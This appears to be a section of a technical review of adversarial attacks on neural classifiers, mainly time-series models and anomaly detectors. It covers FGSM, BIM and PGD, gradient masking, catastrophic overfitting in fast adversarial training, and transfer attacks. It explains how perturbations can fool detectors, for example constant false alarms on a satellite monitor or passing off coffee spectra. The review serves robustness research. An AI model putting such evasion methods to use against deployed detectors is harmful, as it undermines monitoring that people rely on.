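| Length of series | Datasets | Average drop under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| 24–70 | 4 | 7.9 points |
| 80–99 | 15 | 46.2 points |
| 128–176 | 12 | 36.5 points |
| 234–398 | 20 | 40.3 points |
| 426–577 | 16 | 58.6 points |
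| 637–2,709 | 17 | 43.1 points |

The four shortest datasets stand out because accuracy on each fell by no more than 15 points, even under BIM. They are ItalyPowerDemand, synthetic_control and two sets of readings from a Sony robot. But four datasets are a small sample, and the two from the robot are closely related.

The pattern does not hold for series longer than 70 values. On the ten datasets with 80 values, all outlines of finger bones, accuracy fell by an average of 50.4 points, more than on the datasets with over 600 values. It fell by 94.7 points on TwoLeadECG, which has 82 values, the largest drop in the archive, but by 18.1 on MoteStrain, which has 84. If length protected a network by limiting the total perturbation, these two drops should have been almost the same.

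The explanation leaves out how steep the loss is and how close the series lies to a boundary. A steep loss or a nearby boundary can make even a short series easy to fool. Very short series may well be safer, but the results give no reason to expect that a series of 80 values or more gets much protection from being short.

### Simulated data, easy classes and many classes

The other explanation concerns simulated data. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues observe that half of the archive's simulated datasets (CBF, Two_Patterns and synthetic_control) are among the six hardest to attack. They suggest that people designed these datasets around patterns that make sense to humans, so changes too small for a human to see do not alter the classifier's decision.

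The ranking is right if one leaves out DiatomSizeReduction, and it would be an unlikely coincidence. If simulated data had no special tendency to resist, three or more of the six would appear among the six hardest of 84 datasets only about four times in a thousand. That calculation flatters the explanation, though, because the researchers noticed the pattern after seeing the results. The other half of the simulated datasets also behaved quite differently:

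| Simulated dataset | Length | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| synthetic_control | 60 | 100% | 94.3% | 5.7 |
| CBF | 128 | 98.9% | 86.1% | 12.8 |
| Two_Patterns | 128 | 100% | 98.2% | 1.8 |
| ChlorineConcentration | 166 | 83.5% | 12.3% | 71.2 |
| ShapeletSim | 500 | 100% | 53.9% | 46.1 |
| MALLAT | 1,024 | 96.6% | 33.0% | 63.6 |

Accuracy on each of the other three datasets fell by more than the archive average. The three resistant datasets are also the three shortest, so these six datasets are not enough to separate the two explanations.

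Datasets whose classes are easy to tell apart resist the attack only slightly better than the others, if at all. Dau and colleagues list twelve of the 85 datasets on which at least one algorithm classifies every test series correctly. Accuracy fell by an average of 36.6 points on these twelve, compared with 44.4 on the rest. The twelve include the resistant datasets Two_Patterns and synthetic_control, but also Gun_Point, which lost 68.0 points, and ECGFiveDays, which lost 66.0. As with a tilted boundary, perfect accuracy on clean series does not determine how far those series lie from the boundary that a particular network has learned.

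The number of classes seems to matter more, at least when there are many. Accuracy fell by an average of 66.6 points, to 9.5%, on the seven datasets with 25 or more classes, and by 41.2 points on the others. This makes sense geometrically, because a series with dozens of rival classes is more likely to have a boundary nearby in some direction. It doesn't explain why accuracy fell further on TwoLeadECG, which has two classes, than on any of those seven.

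### Coffee beans and engine noise

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues give several reasons someone might attack a time-series classifier. In the Coffee dataset, each series is the spectrum of a coffee sample, and the classifier decides whether the beans are Arabica or Robusta. Arabica sells for more, so a dishonest seller could alter the spectrum of Robusta beans to make them pass as Arabica. The paper plots one Robusta spectrum that the network classifies as Arabica after a small perturbation.

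Under FGSM, accuracy on Coffee fell from 100% to 50%, which means 14 errors in 28 test series. A seller trying to pass off Robusta as Arabica benefits only when the network classifies Robusta as Arabica, and the share of Robusta samples misclassified this way can't be calculated from accuracy alone. The seller would also have to edit the recorded spectrum. Anyone who can do that could replace it with the spectrum of real Arabica, unless another check compared the file with the original measurement. A small perturbation would be useful mainly for getting past such a check.

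Each series in FordA contains 500 measurements of engine noise, and the classifier decides whether the engine has a certain symptom. A hypothetical attacker would want to hide an engine fault. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues compare such an attack to the diesel emissions scandal, in which carmakers were suspected of gaming laboratory tests.

They also used FordA to test different values of the budget ε. As ε grew, BIM reduced accuracy almost to zero, but at larger values FGSM stopped producing examples that fooled the network. They attribute this to FGSM adding the full ε at every time stamp, whether or not this helps to change the class, while BIM moves in small steps. This is consistent with FGSM's linear approximation being less accurate for larger perturbations.

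An attacker allowed a larger perturbation can still use a smaller one, so a network cannot become more robust as the limit ε grows. When accuracy recovers at larger ε, FGSM has become a weaker attack and the network is no safer. FGSM may therefore do the most damage at a value other than 0.1, on FordA or any other dataset. A fairer FGSM test would try several step sizes up to ε on each series and count the network as fooled if any of them worked.

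### Encoders trained without labels

These results all come from one architecture. In a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Classification*, Kroll (2025) attacked three newer models, Series2Vec, TS2Vec and TS-TCC, on the 128 datasets of the 2018 archive, again with a budget of 0.1. All three are self-supervised encoders, which learn to turn a series into a list of features without class labels, for example by learning to recognise two altered copies of the same series as related. A separate classifier, here a support vector machine (SVM), then learns to predict the class from the features.

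| Encoder | Clean | FGSM | BIM | PGD | Differential evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series2Vec | 72.4% | 64.3% | 56.5% | 51.9% | 50.7% |
| TS2Vec | 76.7% | 71.0% | 70.9% | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| TS-TCC | 68.6% | 60.7% | 63.2% | 55.0% | 61.2% |

FGSM lowered these models' accuracy by only 6 to 8 points on average, compared with 43 for ResNet. Kroll attributes TS2Vec's robustness to its training, which teaches the encoder to ignore small changes by comparing altered copies of a series at several time scales.

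Some results suggest instead that the attacks were weak. Kroll used differential evolution, a trial-and-error search that uses no gradients, to find one perturbation to add to every series in a dataset. An attacker who can tailor the perturbation to each series could always choose that common one, so a good white-box attack should do at least as much damage. On Series2Vec, every gradient attack did less damage, and FGSM did much less. On TS-TCC, BIM was weaker than FGSM, although Kroll states that attack strength increases from FGSM to BIM to PGD for all three models. Kroll suspects that TS-TCC's gradients are misleading near the original series, which would make the model look safer than it is.

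The thesis also does not explain how the gradient gets through the SVM. If the attack raised some other loss, such as the one used to train the encoder, it was not optimized directly to change the predicted class. Fink and colleagues describe accuracy under an attack as an optimistic upper bound on robustness, because a failed attack does not rule out a successful perturbation within the budget. This applies especially here, and the low figures are a reason to test these encoders with better attacks before concluding that training without labels protects them.

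Kroll's results are hard to compare directly with the 2019 results for other reasons too. Kroll used 43 more datasets and held back 15% of each training set for other attacks. Fourteen of the older datasets also had different test series, because the 2015 release had accidentally swapped their training and test sets and the 2018 release swapped them back, as Dau and colleagues explain.

Two of Kroll's detailed examples suggest that resistance depends partly on the dataset. On ItalyPowerDemand, PGD left TS2Vec at 95% accuracy, but lowered TS-TCC from 93% to 86% and Series2Vec from 93% to 76%. On ChlorineConcentration, it lowered TS2Vec from 75% to 43% and Series2Vec from 74% to 26%. ResNet had also kept most of its accuracy on ItalyPowerDemand and lost most of it on ChlorineConcentration. However, Series2Vec's 17-point drop on ItalyPowerDemand shows that a short series does not protect every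 model.

The thesis's introduction reports that FGSM cut accuracy on electrocardiograms from 96% to 4%, but these numbers match the 2019 figures for BIM on ECGFiveDays. On that dataset, FGSM lowered accuracy to 30.2%.

### Anomaly detectors

Anomaly detectors flag unusual stretches of a recording, such as those caused by a fault in a satellite. Many predict the next readings and raise an alarm when the prediction error exceeds a threshold. FGSM can use that error as its loss. In *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models’ Adversarial Vulnerability*, Tariq, Le and Woo (2022) attacked three detectors this way, with a budget of 0.1 on standardised data.

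The results for anomaly detectors are mostly F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of alarms that are real anomalies) with recall (the share of anomalies that trigger an alarm). FGSM lowered the F1 of MTAD-GAT, a detector based on a graph neural network, from 0.950 to 0.719 on data from a Mars rover, from 0.894 to 0.804 on data from a satellite that measures soil moisture, and from 0.999 to 0.803 on data from computer servers. It lowered the F1 of MSCRED from 0.890 to 0.493 on synthetic data.

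Tariq and colleagues write that the MSCRED detector flagged everything as an anomaly under attack. That would give a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of anomalies in the dataset, 1.1%, so F1 would be about 0.02. But they report a precision of 0.487 and a recall of 0.500. A detector that called every point normal would score close to this if its scores were averaged over both classes. MSCRED clearly stopped working, but the F1 score does not show whether it flagged every point or none.

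The third detector, CLMPPCA, was being used by the Korean Aerospace Research Institute to monitor its KOMPSAT-5 satellite. Its prediction error is a more direct measure of the attack's effect. FGSM increased that error by a factor of 3 to 30 across the satellite's ten subsystems. The error stayed above the threshold, so the detector raised a constant alarm. The researchers told CLMPPCA's developers, who reproduced the attack on the deployed system. The system was offline when the paper appeared.

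Raising the prediction error causes false alarms, which could lead operators to ignore the detector. To hide a real fault, an attacker instead has to lower the error below the threshold by stepping against the gradient. The CLMPPCA results do not show how well that works.

### Transformers, foundation models and brain signals

More recent evidence on FGSM comes mainly from preprints, and much of it concerns forecasting. Su and colleagues attacked four forecasting models on three datasets, and FGSM raised the mean squared error by between 3.1% and 8.0% on average. The increase for iTransformer was similar, between 4.1% and 8.7%. These small increases probably don't mean that forecasters are robust. One of the TimesNet figures, 3.8%, matches the result of the road-traffic test, where the attack was much weaker because it had to keep each reading consistent across overlapping windows.

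FGSM cannot get a usable gradient from some foundation models, which are large models trained on many datasets before being applied to a new one. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) groups six forecasting models by whether gradient attacks can be used on them. TimesFM, TimeMoE, UniTS and Moirai produce continuous outputs, so an attacker can compute the gradient as usual. Chronos and TabPFN-TS first sort the readings into a fixed set of bins. A small change to a reading usually leaves it in the same bin and has no effect, while a change that moves it to another bin has a sudden effect, so the gradient is zero or undefined. The paper calls standard gradient attacks impractical for these two models. The lack of a usable gradient also protects nearest-neighbour classifiers from FGSM, but it does not rule out attacks that search without gradients or use gradients from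 another model.

Several recent tests use electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record electrical activity in the brain. *SAFE* (2026) sets the perturbation budget as a multiple of the signal's standard deviation, which makes it equivalent to ε on a z-normalised series. *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (2026) reports 99.92% accuracy under FGSM for its defended model on BCI Competition IV-2a, a standard collection of EEGs from people imagining movements.

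That figure would be remarkable even without an attack. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) reports clean accuracies of 41% to 48% for three pretrained EEG models on the same recordings, which it calls BNCI2014001, although the models and test procedures differ. Nearly perfect accuracy on perturbed signals can mean that a defence works, but it can also result from label leaking or an attack that failed for technical reasons. Comparing it with accuracy on the clean signals and under an iterative attack would help distinguish these explanations.

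## One step compared with many steps

For a series of 150 values, the permitted perturbations form a box with 2¹⁵⁰ (about 10⁴⁵) corners, and FGSM tests the network at only one of them. A network that resists FGSM classifies the series correctly at that corner, but it may still fail at another corner or inside the box. A failed attack therefore does not show that the network is robust within the budget, which requires correct classification under every perturbation in the box.

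The robustness of a very small network can be calculated exactly. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and used integer programming to count the test digits that no change of up to 0.1 could make them misclassify. For a network trained with PGD, 96.7% of the digits met this standard. The network's accuracy under a PGD attack was 97.66%, so the attack missed a vulnerability in only about 1% of the test digits. The exact calculation would have taken too long with a budget of 0.3 or for networks trained on larger images. Researchers have to test those networks with attacks, and a weak attack makes a network look safer than it is.

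### BIM and PGD step by step

The basic iterative method (BIM) replaces FGSM's one long step with several short ones of size α:

1. Start at the original input x.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point.
3. Move every value by α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Clip any value that is now more than ε from its original.
5. Go back to step 2, until the attack has taken T steps.

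As a formula, each round computes

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = clip(x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)))

Suppose a reading starts at 0.5, with a budget of 0.1 and steps of 0.04. Three upward steps would take it to 0.62, so clipping brings it back to 0.60. If its gradient then changes sign, the next step lowers it to 0.56. A value can end up anywhere in its range, not only at the limits. Baronov and colleagues, who call the method iFGSM, choose α between ε/T and ε. If α were smaller than ε/T, the attack could never reach the limits.

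Projected gradient descent (PGD) runs the same loop, usually from a random point in the box. "Projection" means moving a point outside the box to the nearest point inside it, which for the max norm is the same as clipping. Different starting points can lead to different peaks of the loss, so an attacker often runs PGD several times and counts the attack as successful if any run fools the network. Wong and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks with 50 steps from each of 10 random starts, which takes 500 gradient computations per image, compared with one for FGSM.

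### What the extra steps can gain

If the loss were linear throughout the box, those 499 extra gradients would not improve the attack. The gradient would be the same everywhere, so every step of BIM would push each value in the same direction until it reached the limit, at the corner FGSM had already chosen. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) state in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that FGSM finds the best perturbation if the input gradient is constant within the budget.

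The FGSM corner is still the worst point if a weaker condition holds, that no gradient entry changes sign anywhere in the box. Moving a value in its FGSM direction then always raises the loss, whatever the other values are. Logistic regression meets this condition, although its loss is curved.

When BIM fools a network on an input where FGSM fails, some of the gradient's signs must have changed inside the box, which could not happen if the loss were linear there. The gap between the two attacks is therefore a measure of how nonlinear the network is. The measure is rough because a loss can curve a lot without any sign changing, and because accuracy changes only when an input crosses a class boundary. In the 2019 tests on the UCR archive, BIM lowered the networks' accuracy by about 13 percentage points more than FGSM did.

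An input with a single value is enough to show how a full step can fail. Suppose there are two classes, and after a change of η the network gives the correct class the score

s(η) = 10(η − 0.4)² − 0.5

and the other class a score of 0. The network is right as long as s is positive. With a budget of 1, and steps of 0.25 for BIM, the attacks go as follows:

| | Change η | Score | Probability of correct class | Loss |
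|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 0 | 1.10 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| FGSM | 1 | 3.10 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| BIM, first step | 0.25 | −0.28 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| BIM, second step | 0.5 | −0.40 | 0.40 | 0.91 |

Based on the slope at the original input, a full step should raise the loss by 2.0. Instead, the loss peaks at 0.4 and then falls, and FGSM ends at a point where the network assigns the correct class a higher probability than before. BIM changes the predicted class with its first step. Its second step goes past the peak, so the third turns back, and the attack then alternates between 0.25 and 0.5, both of which the network misclassifies.

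A shorter FGSM step, of 0.4 for instance, would have worked here too. With two or more values, that is not always true, because the attack may have to turn. Take a network whose score for the correct class is

s = 1 − 2η₁ − η₂ + 4η₁η₂

At the start, raising either value lowers the score, so FGSM raises both by the same amount. A full step with a budget of 1 gives a score of 2. The lowest score FGSM can reach is 0.44, with a step of 0.375, so no step length changes the class. BIM with steps of 0.3 first raises both values to 0.3. Raising the second value further would now increase the score, so BIM lowers it back to 0 and raises the first to 0.6. After these two steps, the score is −0.2 and the class has changed.

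### Nine time-series classifiers

Baronov and colleagues compared the two attacks on three two-class datasets from the UCR archive. PowerCons has series of 144 values, GunPoint 150 and Strawberry 235. For each dataset, they attacked an LSTM (a recurrent network), PatchTST (a transformer) and ResCNN (a convolutional network). FGSM took one step and iFGSM ten. They give the budget only as a range, from 0.3 to 0.4, which is three to four times the budget of the 2019 study. These are the fooling rates:

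| Dataset | Model | FGSM | iFGSM, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons | LSTM | 0.361 | 0.113 |
| PowerCons | PatchTST | 0.382 | 0.674 |
| PowerCons | ResCNN | 0.382 | 0.887 |
| GunPoint | LSTM | 0.533 | 0.820 |
| GunPoint | PatchTST | 0.876 | 0.969 |
| GunPoint | ResCNN | 0.064 | 0.989 |
| Strawberry | LSTM | 0.824 | 0.873 |
| Strawberry | PatchTST | 0.629 | 0.893 |
| Strawberry | ResCNN | 0.227 | 0.969 |

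The ten-step attack did better than FGSM in eight of the nine cases, and the average fooling rate rose from 0.48 to 0.80. The choice of attack also affects which model looks most robust. FGSM changed only 22% of ResCNN's predictions on average, the lowest figure of the three models, while the ten-step attack changed 95%, the highest.

On GunPoint, ResCNN went from 6% to 99%. The most likely reason is that a full step overshoots with such a large budget, as in the one-value example. Baronov and colleagues do not report results for shorter single steps that would confirm this.

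The LSTM on PowerCons is the exception, since one step fooled it three times as often as ten did. Baronov and colleagues do not explain this. The loss may have a low peak close to many of the series. Small steps would climb it and stay there, below the level at which the class changes, while a full step would land beyond it. The ten-step attack's low success rate does not mean that the model is robust. The main subject of their preprint is GENADA, a neural network trained to produce perturbations directly. An iterated version of it fooled the same LSTM on 67.4% of the series, so there were many perturbations that worked, and the ten-step attack missed most of them.

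The exact figures deserve some caution. A fooling rate of 0.064 on GunPoint's 150 test series would be 9.6 series, which is not a whole number, so at least some of the rates are probably averages over runs or batches. The preprint gives neither their spread nor the budget used for each result.

### When gradients mislead the attack

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients do not lead an attack to adversarial perturbations that exist within the budget, so the attack fails and the network looks robust.

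Extreme confidence is one cause of gradient masking, because the input gradient shrinks as a classifier becomes more certain. At a score of 40, logistic regression gives the correct class a probability so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The computed gradient is then zero, so its sign is also zero and FGSM returns the input unchanged. Multiplying all the weights by a large number is enough to cause this, and it doesn't move the class boundaries if the classifier has no constant term. Masking can also occur when the loss bends sharply near the input, so that the slope is correct at the input but useless a short distance away.

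Some results show that an attack is not working properly. One is a ten-step attack doing less damage than a single-step attack, as happened on the PowerCons LSTM, since an attacker allowed ten steps could always take the single long step instead. Another is a search without gradients beating a gradient attack, as happened on one of Kroll's encoders. A third is accuracy leveling off well above zero as the budget grows, since a large enough budget lets the attacker turn any series into one from another class.

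More steps do not always expose the problem. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared over twenty methods of adversarial training on the same networks and tested each with PGD and with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes one without gradients. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies of two of the methods, with a budget of 8/255:

| Training method | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
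|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSAT, a single-step method | 52.40% | 51.70% | 51.46% | 38.33% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 55.05% | 54.28% | 54.17% | 50.49% |

Going from 10 PGD steps to 50 lowered SSAT's accuracy by less than a point, but AutoAttack lowered it by another 13, compared with fewer than 4 for the other network. Such a small drop from extra steps would normally suggest that PGD had found nearly all the adversarial examples. Misleading gradients or a loss function poorly suited to PGD could explain why it hadn't. In either case, the 51% accuracy measured with PGD was too high. Pan and Yao conclude that PGD alone may overestimate robustness.

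### Training on FGSM examples

Gradient masking matters most when a network trains against the same attack that tests it. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed such training in 2014, and a cheap attack was what made it practical. They replaced the usual loss with the average of the loss on the clean input and the loss on its FGSM version:

½ · J(θ, x, y) + ½ · J(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

The equal weights were their first guess, and they did not try others. For every batch of training images, the procedure computes new perturbations from the network's current weights and then updates those weights to lower this average. Because the derivative of the sign function is zero wherever it exists, the update treats each perturbation as fixed and cannot account for how it will change when the network's weights change.

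On MNIST, this training reduced a maxout network's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, with a budget of 0.25. When the network was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained networks on random noise of the same size, to check that the direction of the perturbation mattered. The noise had little effect. Error under FGSM was 86.2% when they added or subtracted ε at random, and 90.4% when they drew the noise uniformly between −ε and ε.

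Adversarial training also slightly reduced the error on clean digits, from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, had an error of 1.14% with ordinary training because it overfitted. With adversarial training, its error averaged 0.782% over five runs. This was the best published result for networks that ignore the arrangement of the pixels, but the difference from the previous best of 0.79% was not statistically significant.

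Logistic regression suggests why this might help. There, FGSM lowers the score of the correct class by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so training against it discourages large weights, much like L1 weight decay, which penalizes that sum directly. Unlike that penalty, the attack's effect on the loss fades once the model classifies an example with a wide enough margin. Goodfellow and colleagues found that an L1 coefficient of just 0.0025 on the first layer of a maxout network left it with over 5% error on the training set, whereas adversarial training worked well with an ε of 0.25.

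All the robustness figures from 2014 were measured with FGSM, the same attack used in training. An error of 17.9% is therefore weak evidence of how the model handles other perturbations in the box, and later work showed how misleading such a figure can be.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues describe adversarial training as a minimisation problem with a maximisation problem inside it. The outer problem is to find weights that make the loss small, and the inner problem is to find the perturbation within the budget that makes it large. PGD approximates the inner maximisation well, but with seven steps it needs seven extra gradients for each update of the weights, while FGSM needs one. Researchers had mostly given up on training with FGSM because the resulting networks did not withstand PGD.

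Wong and colleagues found that many of these networks had been robust for a while. At some point in training, their accuracy under PGD dropped suddenly to zero, an event they named catastrophic overfitting. Small changes to the procedure decided whether it happened. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, they got these results:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
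| FGSM, step of 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Clean accuracy does not reveal the failures, since the two networks with no robustness have the highest clean accuracies in the table.

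Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked one collapse epoch by epoch in a ResNet-18, also trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. At around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Before the collapse, PGD never raised the average loss to more than 1.05 times what FGSM achieved, so a single step was nearly as good as fifty. Afterwards, a single step missed most of the adversarial examples that PGD found.

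They also measured gradient alignment, which is the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the box around it. It is 1 if the loss is linear and close to 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. At the collapse, the alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

This makes sense because the training lowers the loss at the one corner that FGSM picks. A network can get a low loss there by keeping the loss low throughout the box, or by curving the loss so that FGSM picks a harmless corner. The one-value example showed the second case, where the loss was lower at the end of the full step than at the start. The training loss is low in both cases. Label leaking is another way for a network to lower the training loss without becoming robust.

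The bending can also occur in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced the same collapse in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector, which amplifies fine-grained noise, and its weights had grown much larger than those of the others. Setting that filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible in deep networks.

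### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues thought that starting from a random point helped because it gave the network more varied training examples, including some from inside the box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD but moving every finished perturbation to a corner. The network's accuracy under attack was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD, so examples from inside the box were unnecessary.

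They argue instead that a random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter, and the linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. Some values start near the limit they are moving towards, so clipping shortens their step, while others start near the opposite limit and don't get all the way across. With a step of 1.25ε, the average Euclidean norm is about 0.89 times that of an FGSM perturbation. If they are right, plain FGSM with a shorter step should do just as well. They trained a network with a step of 7/255 and no randomness, and it reached 45.35% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.60% for the random start. They stopped training early in both cases.

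This also means that a random start only raises the budget at which the problem appears. In their experiments, it raised the largest budget that worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under attack was back to zero.

Their own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty for low gradient alignment to the training loss. It prevented the collapse at every budget they tried, up to 32/255, but took about three times as long as plain FGSM training because the penalty depends on gradients. On ImageNet, FGSM training with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255 did not collapse even without GradAlign.

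### Remedies from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since looked for fixes that need less computation. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, groups them by strategy, such as adding randomness or adapting the step size. Jie-Chao Zhao and colleagues (2025), for example, set the step size for each training example according to how closely its random starting noise matches the direction of the gradient.

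Other methods act on warning signs. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that for some training images, the FGSM step lowers the loss instead of raising it. A few of these "abnormal" examples appear before the collapse, and the method penalizes them to try to prevent it. In the benchmark results for Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, the version that also adds random noise averaged 8.74% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 11.65 between runs. This spread suggests that some runs collapsed, so the penalty may not be reliable.

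*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. On this account, the network learns to treat the FGSM perturbation as a trigger because a single step explores too few directions. The restriction to corners cannot fully explain the collapse, since PGD examples moved to corners worked well. The LIET method (2025) removes label information during training.

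Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, studied the weights rather than the attack, saving a network's weights and their moving average every 100 batches. Between two checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept an accuracy of 44–46% under PGD throughout. Along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5% while robustness fell by about 70%, so minimizing that loss does almost nothing to reverse the change.

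Testing with three-step PGD would also have missed the collapse. Afterward, the network was still 86% accurate against three-step PGD, although ten-step PGD was already breaking it.

Pan checks accuracy under PGD after each epoch and resets the weights to their average if accuracy has fallen more than 8 points below its best. In four CIFAR-10 runs with this rule, no network collapsed, while two of four did without it. Pan points out, however, that four successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. The result is also sensitive to the threshold. With 10 points instead of 8, the reset came an epoch too late in one run, which ended at 7.94%. The reset works only with a training loss that already keeps the network's outputs for clean and perturbed images close together. It does not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts along with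 the weights.

Pan and Yao's benchmark puts these methods on a common scale, with Pan's later result from the same protocol added here:

| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 33 min |
| FGSM from a random start | 43.09% | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 94 min |
| LIET | 49.99% | 43 min |
| Pan's reset | 50.45% | 63 min |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 117 min |

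Single-step training can thus come very close to PGD with about half the computation or less. Plain FGSM's figure looks surprisingly good for a method that collapses because the benchmark reports each network's best checkpoint, chosen by accuracy under ten-step PGD on a separate set of images. The table therefore doesn't show any collapse after that checkpoint.

### Adversarial training on time series

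Rathore, Basak and colleagues (2021), in *Untargeted, Targeted and Universal Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Time Series*, tried FGSM training on the 54 datasets with more than two classes in the 2015 UCR archive. They started from the ResNets that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues had released. For each training series, they computed one FGSM perturbation with a budget of 0.1, and then trained the network further on the clean and perturbed series together, for 1,500 epochs. Their BIM attack took ten steps. The averages below are over all 54 datasets, calculated from the published results:

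| | Original, FGSM | Original, BIM | Retrained, FGSM | Retrained, BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 54 datasets | 30.6% | 16.0% | 70.8% | 55.6% |
| ChlorineConcentration | 1.6% | 0.9% | 87.9% | 87.8% |
| Adiac | 2.8% | 0.5% | 67.0% | 14.1% |
| OliveOil | 20.0% | 0.0% | 90.0% | 30.0% |
| Meat | 33.3% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 6.7% |
| FaceFour | 70.5% | 42.0% | 54.5% | 54.5% |

Rathore and colleagues conclude that networks trained on FGSM examples can also defend against BIM. Average accuracy rises from 16% to 56%, but the improvement is very uneven. The retrained network for the Meat dataset classified almost every series correctly under FGSM but almost none under BIM.

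That looks like catastrophic overfitting, but we can't tell from the experiment whether it was. Rathore and colleagues write that they used the original network to generate the adversarial samples in all these experiments. This appears to include the test series, in which case no attack used the gradients of a retrained network. The results would then show only how well the retrained networks handle perturbations designed for the original ones, and an attacker with white-box access to the retrained networks could do considerably more damage.

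In the 2014 training procedure, Goodfellow and colleagues recomputed the perturbations for every batch, but here each series kept the same perturbation for all 1,500 epochs. A network can learn to handle one fixed perturbation per series without becoming less sensitive to other small changes in that series.

On 13 of the 54 datasets, the retrained network was more accurate on FGSM series than the original had been on clean ones. On DiatomSizeReduction, the original network's accuracy on clean series was 30.1%, while the retrained network's accuracy on perturbed series was 92.2%. Label leaking is one possible reason, since the attack used the correct labels. But the original network had badly overfitted, so the additional training examples may have made it a better classifier. On FaceFour, retraining seems to have done harm, because the retrained network was less accurate under FGSM than the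 original. The clean accuracy of the retrained networks would help separate these effects, but the published table gives it only for the originals.

A stricter test would run BIM or PGD on the retrained networks' own gradients. It would also have to repeat these attacks during training, because robustness can collapse in less than an epoch while FGSM accuracy rises.

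## Attacking one model with examples made on another

Rathore and colleagues appear to have made every perturbation on the original networks. If so, their results for the retrained networks measure cross-model transfer, in which an example made on one model fools another. FGSM raises the linearised loss of the surrogate, the model that supplied the gradient. Whether the target model's loss also rises depends on how well its gradient matches the surrogate's.

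### When one step works on two models

Let a be the surrogate's input gradient and b the target's. The attacker adds ε · sign(a), so the target's loss changes by approximately

ε · (b₁ · sign(a₁) + b₂ · sign(a₂) + … + bₙ · sign(aₙ))

Wherever the two gradients have the same sign, the step adds ε|bᵢ| to the target's loss, and wherever the signs differ, it subtracts ε|bᵢ|. The attack helps only if the matching values outweigh the others. Here is an example with a budget of 0.1 and two possible targets, B and C:

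| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's gradient | 3 | −1 | 2 | −2 | +0.80 |
| Perturbation | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | |
| B's gradient | 1 | −2 | −0.5 | −1 | +0.35 |
| C's gradient | 1 | −1 | −5 | −1 | −0.20 |

The gradients of B and C each match the surrogate's in three of the four signs. B's loss rises by 0.35, 78% of the increase FGSM would produce using B's own gradient. C's loss falls because C is most sensitive to the third value, where the surrogate's gradient has the opposite sign.

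*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) derives the corresponding result for a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean norm. The transferred attack achieves a share of the white-box gain equal to the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients, which is 0.57 for B and −0.18 for C. This cosine again measures gradient alignment, but between two models at one input instead of one model at two inputs.

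The alignment does not have to be close. Suppose a series has 500 values, the target's gradient entries all have the same size, and the surrogate gets 60% of the signs right. The step then pushes 300 values the right way and 200 the wrong way, which leaves 20% of the white-box gain in the linearised loss. Random signs would typically give a gain or loss of only about 4.5% of the white-box gain. A mediocre surrogate is therefore much better than random signs, although the attacker would need a perturbation five times as large to match the white-box attack.

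*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* identifies two other factors. A target with a large input gradient is easier to fool, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. Attacks also transfer better when the surrogate's loss is stable, meaning that it would change little if the surrogate were trained on another sample of the same data. Otherwise, the perturbation may exploit a peak in the loss that exists only in that surrogate.

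### Why separately trained models make the same mistakes

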